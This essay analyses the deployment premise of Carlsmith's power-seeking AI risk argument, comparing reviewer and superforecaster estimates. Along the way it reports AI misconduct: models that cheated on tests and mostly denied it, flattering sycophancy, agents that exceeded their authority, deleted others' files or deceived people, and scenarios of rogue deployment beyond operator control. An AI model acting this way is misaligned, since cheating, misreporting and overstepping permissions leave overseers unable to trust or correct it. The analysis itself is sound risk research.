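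The model was not seeking power, and OpenAI corrected the error quickly. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. By then the update had reached a very large audience, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to block future launches over problems of this kind, even when user trials looked good.

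Developers' safety policies give more direct evidence of competitive pressure. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception, on the reasoning that if a rival was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic's own contribution would be small.

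That reasoning may be sound for one company, but it becomes dangerous if every company follows it. These clauses mostly cover capabilities such as helping people make weapons, so they are not promises to release power-seeking AI. But they show that two leading developers foresaw that a competitor's conduct could change what they considered acceptable.

Developers also sell models with known kinds of misbehaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most did not admit it when asked. In December the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, based on 25 scenarios involving ordinary work.

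Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so the differences can't all come from how careful each company is. Still, customers can buy models that cheat in most runs, which suggests that a visible fault doesn't always make a system unattractive.

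Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, are a particular concern because a developer can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

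Most of this cheating isn't power-seeking. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. This was careless and possibly damaging, but the agent gained no lasting power. Some real incidents come closer to power-seeking. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which agents both exceeded their authority and deceived people. A few approached the severity needed for a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run outside their operators' control. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, and none seemed able to survive a determined effort to shut it down.

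A developer can limit a valuable product without shelving it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 generally in November 2026, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but made Claude Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model, available only to organisations that apply for access. This restriction mainly addresses misuse by people, however, and wouldn't by itself make a misaligned model safe for approved users.

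Governments have also increased the legal risk to developers when their systems fail. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Of the cases here, it comes closest to power-seeking, though it happened during a test and not after a release.

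Penalties like these could change a developer's calculation. In the invented example, doubling the developer's own cost from 50 to 100 would lower the acceptable risk from 18% to just under 10%. The penalty would have to reach 5,000 to lower the acceptable risk to the 0.2% that suits society. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so for the largest harms, a fine or lawsuit can't replace a check before release.

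## How probable did Carlsmith and his reviewers think this was?

Carlsmith's reviewers gave a probability for each of his premises, assuming that the earlier ones were true. They weren't asked for the chance that someone will deploy a misaligned APS system, a step that comes between premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 is that misaligned systems will be much easier to build than aligned ones and will still look attractive to deploy. Premise 4 is that deployed systems will do over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power.

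These two probabilities still set limits on the missing one. Given premises 1 and 2, the chance that both 3 and 4 are true is:

P(3 and 4) = P(3) × P(4, given 3)

Premise 4 presupposes deployment, so the probability that premise 3 is true and people deploy misaligned systems is at least this product. It is at most the probability of premise 3 alone.

### Carlsmith's own estimates

In 2021 Carlsmith put premise 3 at 40% and premise 4 at 65%. Their product is 26%, so his figures imply a 26% to 40% chance of deployment if APS systems are feasible and in demand.

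Carlsmith expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult, even with fifty years to work on it. He found practical PS-alignment harder to judge, partly because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Tests and the threat of liability also lowered his estimate, while overconfidence, competition and the appeal of useful systems kept it from falling further.

His figure for premise 4 is higher because it assumes that developers can easily build misaligned systems that are tempting to deploy. He left a 35% chance that the premise is false, mainly because people might respond well to earlier, smaller failures, the systems might have limited aims or abilities, and the prospect of such large losses might make everyone careful. Even the Chernobyl disaster, which cost about $770 billion by the figures Carlsmith cites, would fall short of the damage threshold, though premise 4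 counts the damage from all the failures together.

In Carlsmith's introduction, premise 2 refers to strong incentives "to build and deploy" APS systems, but the version that he gave 80% and that the reviewers rated mentions only building them. The incentives to deploy therefore belong in the estimates for premises 3 and 4.

In an appendix, Carlsmith shortened the argument to three premises and gave premise 3 a probability of 35%. The shorter version assumes only that APS systems are feasible, and he thought that fewer misaligned systems would look attractive if there were no strong incentives to build them. His numbers imply how much this matters. If x is the probability of premise 3 without those incentives, then:

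0.35 = (0.80 × 0.40) + (0.20 × x)

This makes x 15%, less than half the figure he gave for a world with strong incentives.

Carlsmith multiplied his six probabilities and got about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. With low and high inputs, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

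In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not revise the individual premises in the report. Shorter timelines alone can't explain the change, because setting premises 1 and 2 to 100% and multiplying by his original probabilities for the other four gives only 9.9%. He had probably become more worried about at least one later premise, or about scenarios that the six premises leave out.

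### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews, and Carlsmith published twelve of them in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Ten reviewers gave figures for both premises: Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Nanda, Thorstad, the anonymous software engineer, the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace.

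| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 52% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 44.1% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03% |

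The median is 57.5% for premise 3 and 64% for premise 4. The median of the products in the last column is about 27%, almost the same as Carlsmith's 26%, but the individual products range from 0.03% to 67.5%.

Two other reviewers' answers don't fit the table. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, used Carlsmith's three-premise version. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he gave 95% to the premise on alignment difficulty, for which Carlsmith's comparable figure is 35%, not 40%. He also gave 95% to the next premise, that deployed systems would then cause an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith had put at 20%. The second anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, did not answer on premise 3 but put premise 4 above 80%.

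These twelve people are not a representative sample of experts. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, chose whom to ask. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format. Carlsmith acknowledged that the people he discussed the subject with most were heavily selected for being worried about it.

The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner wrote that Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2 "seems right to me", and he gave the same numbers as Carlsmith for premises 3 and 4. He may simply have agreed, but the ten reviewers' estimates provide less independent evidence than they would if the reviewers hadn't seen Carlsmith's first.

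Ten of the twelve reviews date from 2021. Carlsmith added Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. The reviewers also expected APS systems to arrive at very different times. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, whereas Wallace gave a 10% chance that they would be feasible by 2070. This matters when interpreting their answers on premise 3, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to work on alignment. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if artificial general intelligence (AGI) came after 2070.

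### Why the reviewers disagreed

A reviewer can give premise 3 a low probability without expecting developers to be careful. Garfinkel accepted most of the reasoning about deployment, but in his answers to Open Philanthropy he put premise 3 at 15% and called it his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. He thought developers might be able to train power-seeking away, which would leave them with few dangerous systems they might be tempted to deploy.

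Wallace's 30% also reflects optimism about alignment. He suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system at all, and he doubted that they would instil goals by anything as crude as training data. If he is right, the knowledge needed to make these systems powerful would also help make them safe. The systems of 2026 offer little support for this so far, since developers have trained very capable agents without a reliable way to inspect their objectives. Despite this optimism, Wallace gave premise 4 a probability of 95%, the highest in the table, so he apparently saw little prospect of avoiding serious failures once misaligned systems were easy to build and attractive to use.

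Thorstad's 0.1% is 150 times lower than Garfinkel's estimate. He wanted a clearer account of planning and strategic awareness, and a positive argument that AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power. He pursued the second point in a later paper. *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results about power-seeking, including a result by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Thorstad mainly objects to the claim that these systems would seek power, so his number is poor evidence about how developers would behave if the systems did.

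Anonymous 1 held nearly the opposite view from Wallace. The engineer gave premise 3 a probability of 80% but premise 4 only 10%, reasoning that early failures would alert people in time to prevent very large ones. By the reasoning at the start of this section, these answers could imply a chance of deployment anywhere from 8% to 80%, because someone who expects people to deploy misaligned systems and then contain the damage could give the same answers as someone who expects people not to deploy them.

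Levinstein and Tarsney raised a different possibility, that humans might willingly hand power to AI systems. Levinstein thought Carlsmith should pay it more attention. Tarsney thought that in some scenarios where humans lose power, humans should have given it to the AI systems but failed to.

Garfinkel found premise 4 hard to estimate at all, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic, costly political unrest or a policy that slowed economic growth. Some of these would be much more alarming signs of a coming loss of control than others. He would have preferred to skip the premise and estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without causing any "damage", for instance by building a thriving economy of their own. Premise 4 would not cover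 that case, even though people would have deployed the systems and lost control of the future.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later paid for a second set of reviews through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The reviewers were 21 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge each other and other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023.

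Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The median final forecast was 58% for premise 3, compared with his own 40%, and 25% for premise 4, compared with his 65%. Multiplying the two medians gives 14.5%.

The superforecasters also gave premises 1 and 2 probabilities of 80% and 90%, higher than Carlsmith's. The table below multiplies the probabilities in order, so each row gives the chance that all the premises up to that point are true.

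| Premises true by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 3 | 21% | 42% |
| 1 to 4 | 13.5% | 10% |
| 1 to 6 | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that developers would face misaligned systems that were tempting to deploy, and they gave a similar chance of a trillion-dollar failure. They differed most from him on the later premises, giving only 5% to the premise that the failures would grow until humanity was permanently disempowered, and 40% to the premise that this would be an existential catastrophe. Their low overall estimate is therefore a weak reason to doubt the deployment premise.

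Their 25% for premise 4 is harder to interpret, because they may have expected developers either to resist the temptation to deploy the systems or to deploy them and then limit the harm. Their confidence that humans would keep control even after a trillion dollars of damage fits the second explanation better, but the figures don't rule out the first.

Carlsmith said he had moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions decades away, where they have less of a track record. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. But he reasoned that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, so lower numbers should make him at least a little less worried.

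That is a reasonable position on the overall risk, but someone who started from Carlsmith's estimates and deferred to the superforecasters on deployment would have to raise premise 3 as well as lower premise 4. Carlsmith compared their answers with his 2021 figures but did not offer new estimates of his own.

### Does multiplying the premises make the risk look too small?

Soares and Kokotajlo both worried that Carlsmith's method pushes the final probability down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a colleague of Soares, calls this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". People may hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability, which lowers the product. They may also fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true, and so treat related claims as nearly independent.

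Suppose that each of six premises deserves a probability of 95%. Their product is about 74%, but a forecaster who puts each at 80% because he is reluctant to go higher gets 26%. With only two premises, the same reluctance would lower the answer from 90% to 64%, so this bias should distort the combined figure for premises 3 and 4 less than the estimate of catastrophe.

Failing to update is the greater danger for those two premises. A reviewer estimating premise 4 has to assume that alignment has proved difficult and that the faulty systems look good enough to tempt people to deploy them. Carlsmith tried to do this, and said granting premises 2 and 3 raised his estimate for premise 4 "a lot". Soares thought even his own three figures, which multiply to 77%, were probably too low because he had not corrected enough for the fallacy.

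Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The fallacy could explain this gap, but so could catastrophes that the premises don't cover.

Carlsmith took the objection seriously but did not think it was a reason to stop breaking arguments into parts. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that a single estimate can hide how many separate things have to happen. He also restated the argument with fewer premises, and again as a list of ways that things could go well, and all the versions gave about the same answer. But he had deliberately made the numbers consistent, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises, so the agreement is weaker support than it would otherwise be.

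The superforecasters answered an extra question about whether multiplying gave them a different result from estimating the risk directly. As a group, they put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%, five times the 0.2% from multiplying their medians. But this kind of gap can arise without bias, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of each person's product. Among Carlsmith's ten reviewers, for example, multiplying the two medians gives 37%, while the median product is 27%.

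### Deployments that the premises leave out

Lifland objected that people might also deploy misaligned systems that don't look attractive, even superficially. Premise 3 excludes such cases, so its probability can't include them. He thought the omission was part of a wider problem with asking what would have to go wrong, and preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely. When many groups can build dangerous systems, reaching that state means dealing with all of them, and he thought Carlsmith's framing made this look easier than it is.

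Soares gave some extra probability to catastrophes outside the premises, mostly ones that begin with unintentional deployment. Carlsmith suggested two other ways such a catastrophe could happen: someone might build and deploy an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or people might "mess up anyway" even if alignment is easy.

The last possibility is a particular problem for anyone using premise 3 to estimate the chance of deployment, because a careless developer could still build and release a misaligned system even if premise 3 were false. Carlsmith accepted that his premises gave only a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. He said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points to his original 5% for the cases his premises left out, and called the adjustment "especially unprincipled".
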